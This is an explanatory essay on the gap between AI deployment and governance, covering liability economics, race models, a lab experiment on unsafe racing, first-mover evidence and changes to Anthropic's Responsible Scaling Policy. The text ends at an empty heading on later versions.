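# Why AI Deployment Runs Ahead of Law, Regulation and Ethical Rules

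## The governance gap and its three proposed causes

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) often release their systems before lawmakers have written rules for them, or before the rules take effect. Most of these systems are general-purpose models, which learn from very large amounts of data and can then write text and software, answer technical questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Companies that train the most capable models are called frontier developers, though each law sets its own threshold for the term. The *governance gap* is the difference between what AI systems in use can do and what binding, enforced rules cover.

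According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review for governments that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Most such commitments are voluntary rather than binding. A company can drop a voluntary policy when it becomes inconvenient, so the policy narrows the governance gap only where a law holds the company to it.

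There are three common explanations for the gap. One is first-mover advantage, the lasting gain a company gets from releasing a product before its rivals. Another is weak transparency duties, since the law seldom requires developers to publish what they know about their models or report it to an authority. The third is the liability regime, the rules that determine who pays for harm, what a victim must prove and how much the payer owes. If developers rarely have to pay under those rules, they have less financial reason to spend money on precautions, because other people bear most of the harm from carelessness.

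### Three kinds of lag

Bennett Moses (2003) pointed out in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that people who complain that law cannot "keep up" with technology seldom define what that would mean. All conduct is subject to law, including conduct that uses a new device. Murder is a crime whether the killer uses bare hands or a high-technology weapon. So a claim that law lags behind AI needs to specify which rule is missing or what is wrong with the existing one.

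Sometimes no rule exists, but this is less common than it sounds because general laws cover many cases. About four months after ChatGPT launched, Italy's data protection authority acted against it under the EU's general data protection law, which predates ChatGPT by years.

In other cases a rule exists but does not cover the system. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act dealt with systems designed for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. Emborg (2023), in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem*, describes how this omission troubled the negotiators into the last weeks of their talks. A statute in force is harder to fix than a draft, and some current rules use thresholds based on how much computing power a developer spends on training a model. Developers can now also improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it works on an answer, which,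 as Bengio and colleagues note, may weaken these thresholds.

In other cases, a rule covers the system but nobody enforces it. The authority may lack staff or powers, it may never learn of the breach, or the duty may not apply yet. Liu (2026) notes in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a paper about robots that run on AI models, that under the amended EU dates the AI Act's core requirements for many high-risk systems apply only from December 2027. Liu also proposes that a lag ends only when an enforceable obligation changes, a formal review begins, or funded support reaches the people affected. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. By this standard, a regulator can react quickly to everything it sees and still lag badly if companies report only a small share of their deployments.

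Liu describes the result as a mismatch among existing instruments rather than a regulatory vacuum, which is a fair description of AI law more widely. Passing another statute may therefore do little where the problem is coverage or enforcement.

### Why rules arrive late

The *pacing problem* is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. The legal scholar Gary Marchant argued in 2011 that technology was changing at an exponential pace while legislatures, agencies and courts were, if anything, slowing down. Emborg illustrates the speed with adoption figures. Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram two and a half years, and ChatGPT two months.

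Some of the delay is deliberate. Karanai Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for actuaries, observes that innovation normally comes before regulation and reserves the term "pacing problem" for lags that are out of all proportion. Regulators wait because early rules might stifle a useful product, and because many technologies fail before they need any rules. They also expect a published rule to stand for a long time, so they are reluctant to publish a bad one. Companies can exploit this delay. Karanai Margan describes firms that enter a market where the law is unclear or hostile, grow quickly, and then mobilize their users to lobby for them, until a ban is no longer politically feasible. The company's head start then helps to produce the legal lag. Observers named this tactic "Travis's law" after Travis Kalanick, the former chief executive of Uber.

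David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the underlying problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), who quote this passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people cite the *Collingridge dilemma* far more often than they read the rest of the work. Collingridge went on to propose ways around the dilemma: keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that society can reverse, choosing technologies that tolerate error, and managing entrenchment before it sets in.

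*Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that the Collingridge dilemma is real but less disabling than its starkest versions imply. Control of car exhaust came late but caught up. The cars were new, but chemists understood what came out of the tailpipe. Parson judges that nuclear power, which Collingridge took as the clearest example of the dilemma, has a good safety record because a small number of competent operators run the plants and build in several layers of protection. Parson finds control hardest where the mechanism of harm is new, the risk depends on how people respond, or the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined capability.

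General-purpose AI fits that last group well. But as with nuclear power, regulators have few developers to watch, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That advantage shrinks once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can withdraw them.

Current policy writing mostly uses a newer term, the *evidence dilemma*. The *International AI Safety Report* used it in January 2025 to describe the position of policymakers who must weigh imminent advances without a large body of scientific evidence, and Bengio and colleagues kept it in the 2026 edition. A government that acts early may lock in rules that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for proof leaves people exposed. Collingridge worried chiefly about losing control through delay, and the evidence dilemma adds the harm that occurs while evidence is being gathered.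 A law can try to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as an attempt to do this, since it requires companies to disclose how they manage risk and the evidence behind their practices.

*Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a Policy Delphi study of European AI governance, questioned a panel of experts over several rounds. Most respondents expected AI to outrun governments' capacity to regulate it within the next decade, though they thought this very undesirable. One respondent objected to the idea that regulation must lag, calling it "an old argument and not universally true". Expert forecasts are weak evidence about the causes of the lag because they do not show whether legislatures are slow or unwilling to act.

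Dickinson (2026) rejects the premise that law needs reinforcing at all. Dickinson argues that new technologies from the printing press to ChatGPT have provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the legislation has protected established firms, discouraged experiment and replaced durable principles with brittle special rules. Dickinson would rely instead on the general tools of the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case. Much of this is compatible with Bennett Moses's point about murder. But for accidents, the main common-law tool is a lawsuit after the harm, and how well it protects people depends on whether the prospect of damages changes what a company does beforehand.

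### Externalities, hidden information and damages

An *externality* is a cost of an activity that falls on someone other than the people who decide on it. If an AI system helps a user make fake intimate images, the harm falls on the person in the images, and by default neither the developer nor the user bears it. Parson writes that an innovation's benefits are usually immediate and go to identifiable private parties, while its harms tend to be delayed, diffuse and collective. Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that holds a model back for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Bengio and colleagues see the same pressure among governments that regard AI as a strategic asset.

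*Information asymmetry* means that one party knows things that another needs to know. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests. They also use models internally that are more capable than any they sell. Outsiders cannot easily check this information because repeating the training would be extremely expensive. Some secrecy is legitimate because it protects intellectual property and security. But secrecy also makes harm harder to trace, and a victim who cannot show what went wrong will struggle to win in court.

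Damages can in principle correct an externality by making the party that caused the harm pay for it. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) gives the standard economic account. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. Under *strict liability*, the company pays h whenever it causes an accident, whether or not it was careless. Its expected costs are then also x + p(x)h, so if it minimizes them, it chooses the amount of care that is best for society.

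*Negligence*, the more common rule, makes the company pay only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. This can lead companies to take the same level of care, but the court has to know what adequate care would have been. Companies can also do too much of a risky activity without being liable, as long as they do it carefully. Shavell says courts would find it hard to fit research and development into a negligence standard, and the timing of a model's release seems similar.

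Under either rule, the deterrent is weaker when an injurer may never face a successful claim or may be unable to pay it. Economists call an injurer who cannot pay judgment-proof. If the only problem is that some injurers escape liability, courts can raise the award. For example, if an injurer pays in only half of all cases, double damages restore the full expected cost. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that deterrence ordinarily calls for such extra damages only in this situation.

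Regulation has a different weakness, which is that the regulator knows too little about the risk. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) weighs this against the weaknesses of liability, where those who cause harm may be unable to pay for it or may never be sued. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) adds administrative costs to the considerations that should decide between the two. Frontier AI developers understand their models much better than any authority does, which favors liability, but the largest harms could exceed a developer's assets and be hard to trace, which favors regulation. Bengio and colleagues add that several parties share responsibility for an AI system, including the model's developer, the business that deploys it and the person who uses it, and they consider it uncertain whether existing liability law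 can cope.

### When waiting pays

One inequality brings the three explanations together. Suppose that a company has a finished model and can release it now or spend some months on further safety work. The variables are these:

- Δp is the fall in the probability of a serious accident that the extra work would bring.
- q is the chance that someone discovers the harm and traces it to the company.
- H is the harm in dollars, and s is the share of it that courts award.
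- A is the most the company can pay.
- D is the profit the company loses by waiting.

A successful claim costs the company sH or A, whichever is smaller. Waiting therefore saves it Δp × q × min(sH, A) in expected damages. If it cares only about expected profit, it delays the release only if

**Δp × q × min(sH, A) > D**

First-mover advantage enters through D, and researchers use formal models of AI races to study what makes D large. Transparency duties mainly affect q. Liability law sets s and can raise A, for example by requiring insurance or minimum assets.

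Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm, safety work would cut its probability by two percentage points, and q and s are both 0.5. Courts would award $5 billion, but the company could pay only $3 billion. Waiting for the safety work would therefore avoid expected damages of 0.02 × 0.5 × $3 billion, or $30 million. If waiting costs $120 million in profit, the company releases the model without it.

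Society would gain if the company waited, even though the company would lose. Waiting avoids 0.02 × $10 billion, or $200 million, of expected harm. The delay costs society less than it costs the company, say $40 million, because much of the profit the company gives up goes to a rival whose customers still get a product. Society's net gain would be $160 million.

Now repair the causes, alone and in pairs. "Full damages" here means that courts award the whole harm and the company can pay it.

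| Repair | Expected damages avoided by waiting | Profit lost by waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30m | $120m | Release |
| All harm traced (q = 1) | $60m | $120m | Release |
| Full damages (s = 1, A at least $10bn) | $100m | $120m | Release |
| Weaker race (D = $50m) | $30m | $50m | Release |
| All harm traced, full damages | $200m | $120m | Wait |
| All harm traced, weaker race | $60m | $50m | Wait |
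| Full damages, weaker race | $100m | $50m | Wait |

Fixing any two of the causes changes the decision, but fixing only one does not. Someone who saw a single reform fail might therefore conclude that it addressed the wrong cause, when it had addressed a real one and another also needed fixing.

The liability repair requires raising both the awards and the company's ability to pay them. If courts awarded the full $10 billion but the company could still pay only $3 billion, expected damages would stay at $30 million. If the company could pay more but awards did not rise, expected damages would reach $50 million. Double damages would restore the full $200 million, and so change the company's decision without any other repair, but only if the company could pay $20 billion.

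These numbers are only illustrative. With other numbers, one repair would be enough. For example, if D were $90 million from the start, full damages alone would make the company wait. The inequality also assumes that the company knows Δp, which is optimistic because tests before release predict behavior in use poorly. It leaves out lost reputation, regulatory fines and the scruples of managers and staff, all of which can make a company wait when damages would not. A regulator with the power to forbid the release can make the decision for the company.

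### When is the gap structural?

People often call the governance gap structural, meaning that it comes from the situation rather than from any particular government's choices. One way to test this is to ask whether a single country could close the gap by changing its policy. If it could but has not, that country's politics explain the gap.

A country can raise q by requiring disclosure, and it can change s and A through its courts and insurance rules, at least for harm that its courts can reach. It has less control over D, which depends partly on rivals abroad. In the worked example, a country that secured both full tracing and full damages would raise expected damages to $200 million. That would be enough to make the company wait even if the race continued, so the gap there is not structural. If foreign competition pushed D above $200 million, those two reforms would no longer be enough,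 and the country would have to forbid the release or find partners.

Cross-border trade complicates the test. Bengio and colleagues note that a system built in one country often causes harm in another, and that firms may move to escape stricter rules. But a country with a large market can set conditions for foreign companies that want to sell there. AI development is also concentrated in two countries, with the United States producing 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 and China 24.2%, by the count that Bengio and colleagues reproduce. A gap that persists after a small country changes its policy may close if the United States makes the same change, so the test has to specify both the country and the policy change.

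## A laboratory race between safe and unsafe development

How much profit a company loses by waiting depends on what its rivals do in the meantime. Researchers can't rerun the AI industry without competition to measure this, so they use mathematical models and, more recently, experiments in which volunteers play the companies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports one such experiment, in which pairs of strangers chose in each round between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. It builds on the idea that a race can reward carelessness, which is easiest to see in an older model.

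### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model has these parts:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
- s is the safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
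- e is enmity. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is large, a team that skips all of them gains only one point on a long scale.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. This is plausible because a laboratory knows its budget but not how hard the problem is. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams keep reducing safety until the gain equals the loss, at **s = μ/(en)**. If that number exceeds 1, they choose complete safety.

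With e = 1 and μ = 1.5, two teams at complete safety each gain 1/1.5, or about 0.67, and lose 0.5 per unit of safety they trim, so both trim. They stop at s = 0.75, where the gain has fallen to 0.5 and equals the loss. The risk of disaster is now 25%, and neither team has gained anything, because each still wins half the time.

With five teams the gain from trimming is the same, but each team expects to win only one time in five, so the added risk matters less to it. Safety falls to 0.3. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* also cover teams that know more, and for the same values of e and μ they give these risks of disaster:

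| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% |
| Its own capability only | 50% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 75% |

Knowledge of capability raises the danger because teams learn when taking care would lose them the race. A team that knows it is weak can win only against an even weaker rival, so it takes more risk. With two teams, each sets its safety at half its capability, and even the strongest possible team reaches only 0.75. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes as much care as it can without losing its lead. At e = 1, its safety equals its lead over the runner-up, up to a lead of one point. The average lead between two teams is half a point, and when the teams are nearly tied, the leader takes almost no care.

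Neither result holds in every case. When enmity is 0.5, μ is 6 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and μ of 0.5, the risk is higher when capabilities are private (78%) than when they are public (67%).

This complicates the case for transparency duties, which help victims trace harm but might also let rivals learn how close they are. In the model, however, the dangerous knowledge is about capability, and a law can require companies to publish their safety practices without disclosing their progress.

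In the model, a disaster leaves every team with nothing, so the teams have a selfish reason to avoid one, but they still cut corners. The model leaves out harm to outsiders. If outsiders bore part of the loss, the teams would have less reason to avoid a disaster.

### How the experiment worked

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people. Their average age was 28.5, and 44% were South African. Each participant played a company in a race for "technological supremacy" against one other participant. In every round, the two players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time.

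Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit for the round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. These sums hardly mattered compared with the prize of 100 units, worth £2, for the player who had moved the most steps by the end. Players who tied split the prize.

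Players who chose Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race, but only if they won or tied for first. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. Someone who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine under the 60% maximum faced a 40% risk. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so players could not wait for a known last round to speed up. Races averaged 9.56 rounds.

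The expected earnings for players who never change their choice, in units, show what the treatments did to the incentives:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 |

A player who always chooses Safe against an Unsafe rival earns about 5 units in every treatment. In the 60% treatment, two players who trust each other therefore do best by both choosing Safe, but a player who expects the other to choose Unsafe does better by choosing Unsafe too. That trust is fragile, because a player who chooses Unsafe once and Safe from then on finishes half a step ahead of an always-Safe rival and takes the prize at little risk.

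### What the players did

The two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance both failed. They expected less Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both. They also expected people's appetite for risk, as measured by a choice among gambles, to predict Unsafe play, and it did not. After seeing this they added the 10% treatment, where the rate was 64%. That difference is modest and only just statistically significant. (One figure caption in the paper gives its direction the wrong way round.)

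The claim in the title comes from exploratory analysis, which researchers do after looking at the data. The percentages below follow from the coefficients of the statistical model that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance. Each is the predicted chance that a player in a typical pair would choose Unsafe, at average levels of maximum risk and appetite for risk.

| Choices in the previous round | One step behind | Level | One step ahead |
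|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| Only the rival Unsafe | 66% | 69% | 71% |
| Only the player Unsafe | 45% | 47% | 48% |
| Both Unsafe | 54% | 61% | 68% |

Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. After a round in which both had chosen Unsafe, players who were behind chose it less often. None of the position effects in this model is significant at the 5% level. In a different model, the effect after mutual Safe play is just significant (p = 0.048), but only if the analysis also accounts for each player's first choice.

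So the title claims more than the data support, though the data may also understate the effect. Each Unsafe choice gains an extra half step, so a player a full step ahead has chosen Unsafe two more times than the rival. People who habitually choose Unsafe therefore tend to be in front, which could hide a real fear of falling behind.

The evidence that players react to each other is stronger. In the simplest models, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplies the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4. In the pre-registered model, the multiplier is only 1.3 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). That model gives each pair its own baseline, so if two players have led each other to keep choosing Unsafe, it counts part of that behavior as a trait of the pair. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that neither figure isolates the causal effect of a rival's move.

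To explain the pattern, they simulated a population in which each player follows one of four strategies: always play Safe, always play Unsafe, open with Safe and then copy the rival's last move, or open with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. Players tend to imitate others who earn more, and sometimes switch strategies at random. When imitation is strong, always playing Unsafe dominates if the maximum risk is below about 20%. Between 20% and 60%, the copiers who open with Unsafe take over, and above 60%, the copiers who open with Safe do.

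Strong imitation would nearly eliminate Unsafe play at 90%, but people chose Unsafe far more often than that. The model fits best when imitation is so weak that a player who sees someone else earn 50 units more adopts that strategy with a probability of 62%, compared with 50% by chance. That much randomness keeps all four strategies in use, and an even mix of them would produce about half Unsafe choices whatever the players' motives, so matching the observed rates of 56% to 64% is not a demanding test of the model.

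### From players to companies

Every participant had a rival, and Unsafe paid more in every round. Without a comparison group that developed alone, the experiment cannot show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition rather than the higher payoff. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure. That may be right, but they acknowledge that they held the competitive structure constant, so they did not test whether reducing the pressure would help.

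The stakes were a few pounds, and the players were individuals who decided within two minutes. A company has lawyers, regulators, a reputation and staff who may object, all of which could make it more careful than a player. But a setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, while much of the harm from a careless AI release falls on other people. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

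The treatments are a crude test of liability, since they changed how much a careless winner could expect to lose. Raising the maximum risk from 10% to 60% lowered Unsafe play by about eight percentage points, but raising it to 90% lowered it no further. If companies behaved the same way, larger damages would help a little but would not stop a race. However, a company with staff to assess financial risk would probably respond more to a 90% chance of losing everything than these players did.

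The experiment shows only that people with no special taste for risk will often choose the unsafe option when it also moves them ahead, even at considerable risk to their own earnings.

### Does being first pay?

Both the model and the game assume a large prize for the winner. Business researchers have long asked whether real markets offer one. In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), the standard account, the management scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery describe three ways a company can benefit from being first. It can gain a technological lead, because it learns by producing and can patent what it learns. It can buy scarce assets, such as the best sites or suppliers, before rivals arrive. And its customers may stay because switching is costly or because they trust the product they know. In AI, the scarce assets are advanced chips, electricity and skilled researchers, and switching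 costs arise when a business builds its software around one company's model.

Lieberman and Montgomery also described advantages of entering a market later. Followers can copy at a fraction of the original cost and can wait to see what customers want. A change in technology can make the pioneer's investments worthless, and pioneers are often slow to abandon them.

Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis found in *Pioneer Advantage* (1993) that the advantages of following often outweigh those of being first. Earlier studies had credited pioneers with large market shares, but many relied on surveys of surviving companies, which tend to call themselves pioneers. Golder and Tellis reconstructed the history of 50 product categories from contemporary records. Almost half the pioneers had failed, and their average market share was about 10%. The companies that led these markets early in their growth entered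 an average of 13 years after the pioneer. AI markets move much faster than the consumer goods markets in that sample, so the 13-year delay does not apply to them, but the bias in the earlier studies is a good reason to distrust accounts of successful companies.

### ChatGPT and Google

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google had already announced a similar conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but kept it from the general public, partly out of concern for the company's reputation. Meta had released its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to American users in August 2022. According to The New York Times, OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out, using an older model, because some executives feared that a rival would launch a chatbot first.

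Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks, the same newspaper reported. In January 2023 it described an internal presentation in which Google planned to speed up its product reviews and "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6. A promotional example contained a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google still opened Bard to users in March. In April, citing internal documents and interviews with current and former staff, Bloomberg reported that some employees who tested Bard had asked Google not to launch it. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority.

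Google had held back for more than a year, then changed its standards within about two months of a rival's release. Given the timing, competition is the obvious explanation, and it was strong enough to override caution that no law had required. The episode is weaker evidence of harm, because Bard's best-known early failure cost Google's shareholders more than anyone else, and Google may have been too cautious before.

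The case is mixed evidence for first-mover advantage. OpenAI kept the audience its early start brought, reporting 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, but it lost its technical lead. Google's Gemini 3 did so well in November 2025 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared his own code red.

### How long a lead lasts in late 2026

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough measure of how quickly followers catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of each major open-weight release on a combined index of tests. The best open-weight model on December 3, 2026 was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

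These lags show no clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average lag of about four months and notes that the gap resets with each release cycle. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). All these figures may understate the true lead because, as Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

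Prices also fall quickly, though estimates vary widely by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of solving a problem fell about threefold a year on one mathematics test and 24.5-fold a year on another. It cites a second study in which the price of a given level of performance fell between tenfold and a thousandfold a year, depending on the level.

A company therefore cannot rely for long on income from a model it has already released. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) observe that open models can now do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. They also describe a fear that models will become a commodity, which would be disastrous for the leading laboratories' profit margins.

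A short lead can still be worth racing for, because it can earn a lot while it lasts. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion in August 2026, or more than $16 billion a quarter. If a three-month delay lost it only 2% of a quarter's sales, that would be over $300 million. A short lead also makes delay more dangerous, because three months of extra safety work could use up the whole lead. Epoch AI, a research group, makes a similar point in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, a selection from its own work. It says that because small open models trail the frontier by a year or less, companies must keep building better models or compete on other services. Fast catch-up can therefore make a race worse, as in the Armstrong model, where the leader's safety falls as its lead shrinks if everyone can see the scores.

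Investors and managers are behaving as if scale will be profitable. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same count, divides the total into $1.3 trillion of leases and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Alphabet alone has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its figure a year earlier. The count includes some items unrelated to data centers, such as Meta's consumer hardware and Amazon's content licenses.

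The commitments fit Lieberman and Montgomery's second mechanism, since a company that has reserved power and chips for years ahead keeps them from its rivals. They do not prove that the mechanism works, because the companies also need the equipment to serve existing customers, and all five could be wrong. But the commitments can make waiting more expensive even if they were unwise. Some of Meta's leases run for 30 years, and the payments are due even if a new model that would have helped cover them is late.

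### A race that nobody wins for long

Governments also describe AI development as a race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has secured its lead in AI. Abiri argues that delaying the rules makes sense only if three things are true: a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow companies down enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than the haste takes away.

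Abiri's case against the lasting lead rests mainly on how quickly China caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and American firms attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes this to cheaper computation, published models and research, and researchers who take their know-how to new employers. American export controls on chips did not prevent it, and may have pushed Chinese firms to use their hardware more efficiently.

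The figures for late 2026 broadly support Abiri, since a Chinese model that anyone can download is about three months behind the best closed model on sale. Three things weaken the argument. Some of the gaps shrank on tests that the best models had almost mastered, such as the general-knowledge test MMLU, where scores have to converge near the maximum. The lag in cybersecurity, which matters more for national security than an average score, is about twice as long. And a country that is three months ahead after every release has a lasting advantage, even though no single model keeps its lead. Abiri concedes that a year of superiority could justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive strategic benefits, but doubts that it would. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed the opposite, that the first powerful AI would transform the world and settle the race.

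Even if Abiri is right, companies and governments may go on racing because they believe otherwise. Abiri notes that critics of the arms-race story accept that perceived competition shapes policy. A company decides based on what it expects to lose by waiting, and that expectation can be wrong. Fear of rival chatbots led OpenAI to hurry ChatGPT out, and no rival had to release one first. A more skeptical company is also under pressure, because it still has to compete with companies that believe in the race. Several developers have described this problem when explaining why they will not slow down alone.

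It still matters whether the belief is false, because better evidence about how fast leads fade might persuade a government that it can adopt safety rules without falling too far behind, or an investor that no company will take the whole market. Such evidence would not prevent a company from losing customers when the loss during a three-month delay is real.

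## Anthropic's pause pledge and the 2026 calls to slow down

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to stop whenever its precautions fell behind, whatever its rivals did. It withdrew the promise in February 2026. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, and in November Anthropic postponed training its next model. No law required a pause at any point, so these decisions are a fairly direct test of how much competition influences what a developer does.

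### The 2023 promise

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, sorted safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, by analogy with the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, expecting to define them as models improved. If a model was about to become too capable for the safeguards at its level, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

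Anthropic hoped that its own staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and that other companies would copy the policy. It also hoped that governments would step in by the time models needed safeguards that no company could build alone. The first two hopes partly came true. In a post assessing the policy, Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to build better classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for weapons-related content. The company put ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and GovAI notes that these frameworks later became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

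The pledge had exceptions from the start. The 2023 text allowed for looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. In October 2024, sixteen months before it rewrote the pledge, Anthropic added a footnote that let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. To do so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

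### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, contains no general promise to stop when safeguards fall short. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do by itself separately from the measures it thinks every frontier developer should take. Of the industry-wide measures, it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

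The two lists are similar for lesser dangers but differ widely for greater ones. For models that could help a person with an undergraduate science degree make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic promises to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet the industry standard. For models that could automate the work of large research teams, the industry standard calls for a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. For those models, Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep thorough records of its internal development, test the model's behavior and publish reports. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI that advanced.

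Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Officer, a channel for staff to report breaches, and a ban on contracts that discourage employees from raising safety concerns publicly. It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it calls "not hard commitments", and Risk Reports every three to six months. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model on the ground that competitors' models are already as dangerous, it must explain the comparison in the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must then approve it. Anthropic must commission an outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a safety researcher would need.

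Anthropic thus replaced most of its promise to stop with a promise to explain why it was continuing. The new promise could still restrain the company, because an embarrassing explanation could harm its reputation, but that depends on how readers react.

A remnant of the old pledge survives in an appendix on competitors, which covers three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
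| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

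The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Companies are most tempted to cut corners in that case, and it is also the most likely one, since Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has promised to pause mainly when it would lose little by pausing. Its promise in the first row matches the behavior of the leader in the Armstrong race model, who takes only as much care as the lead allows.

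### Later versions

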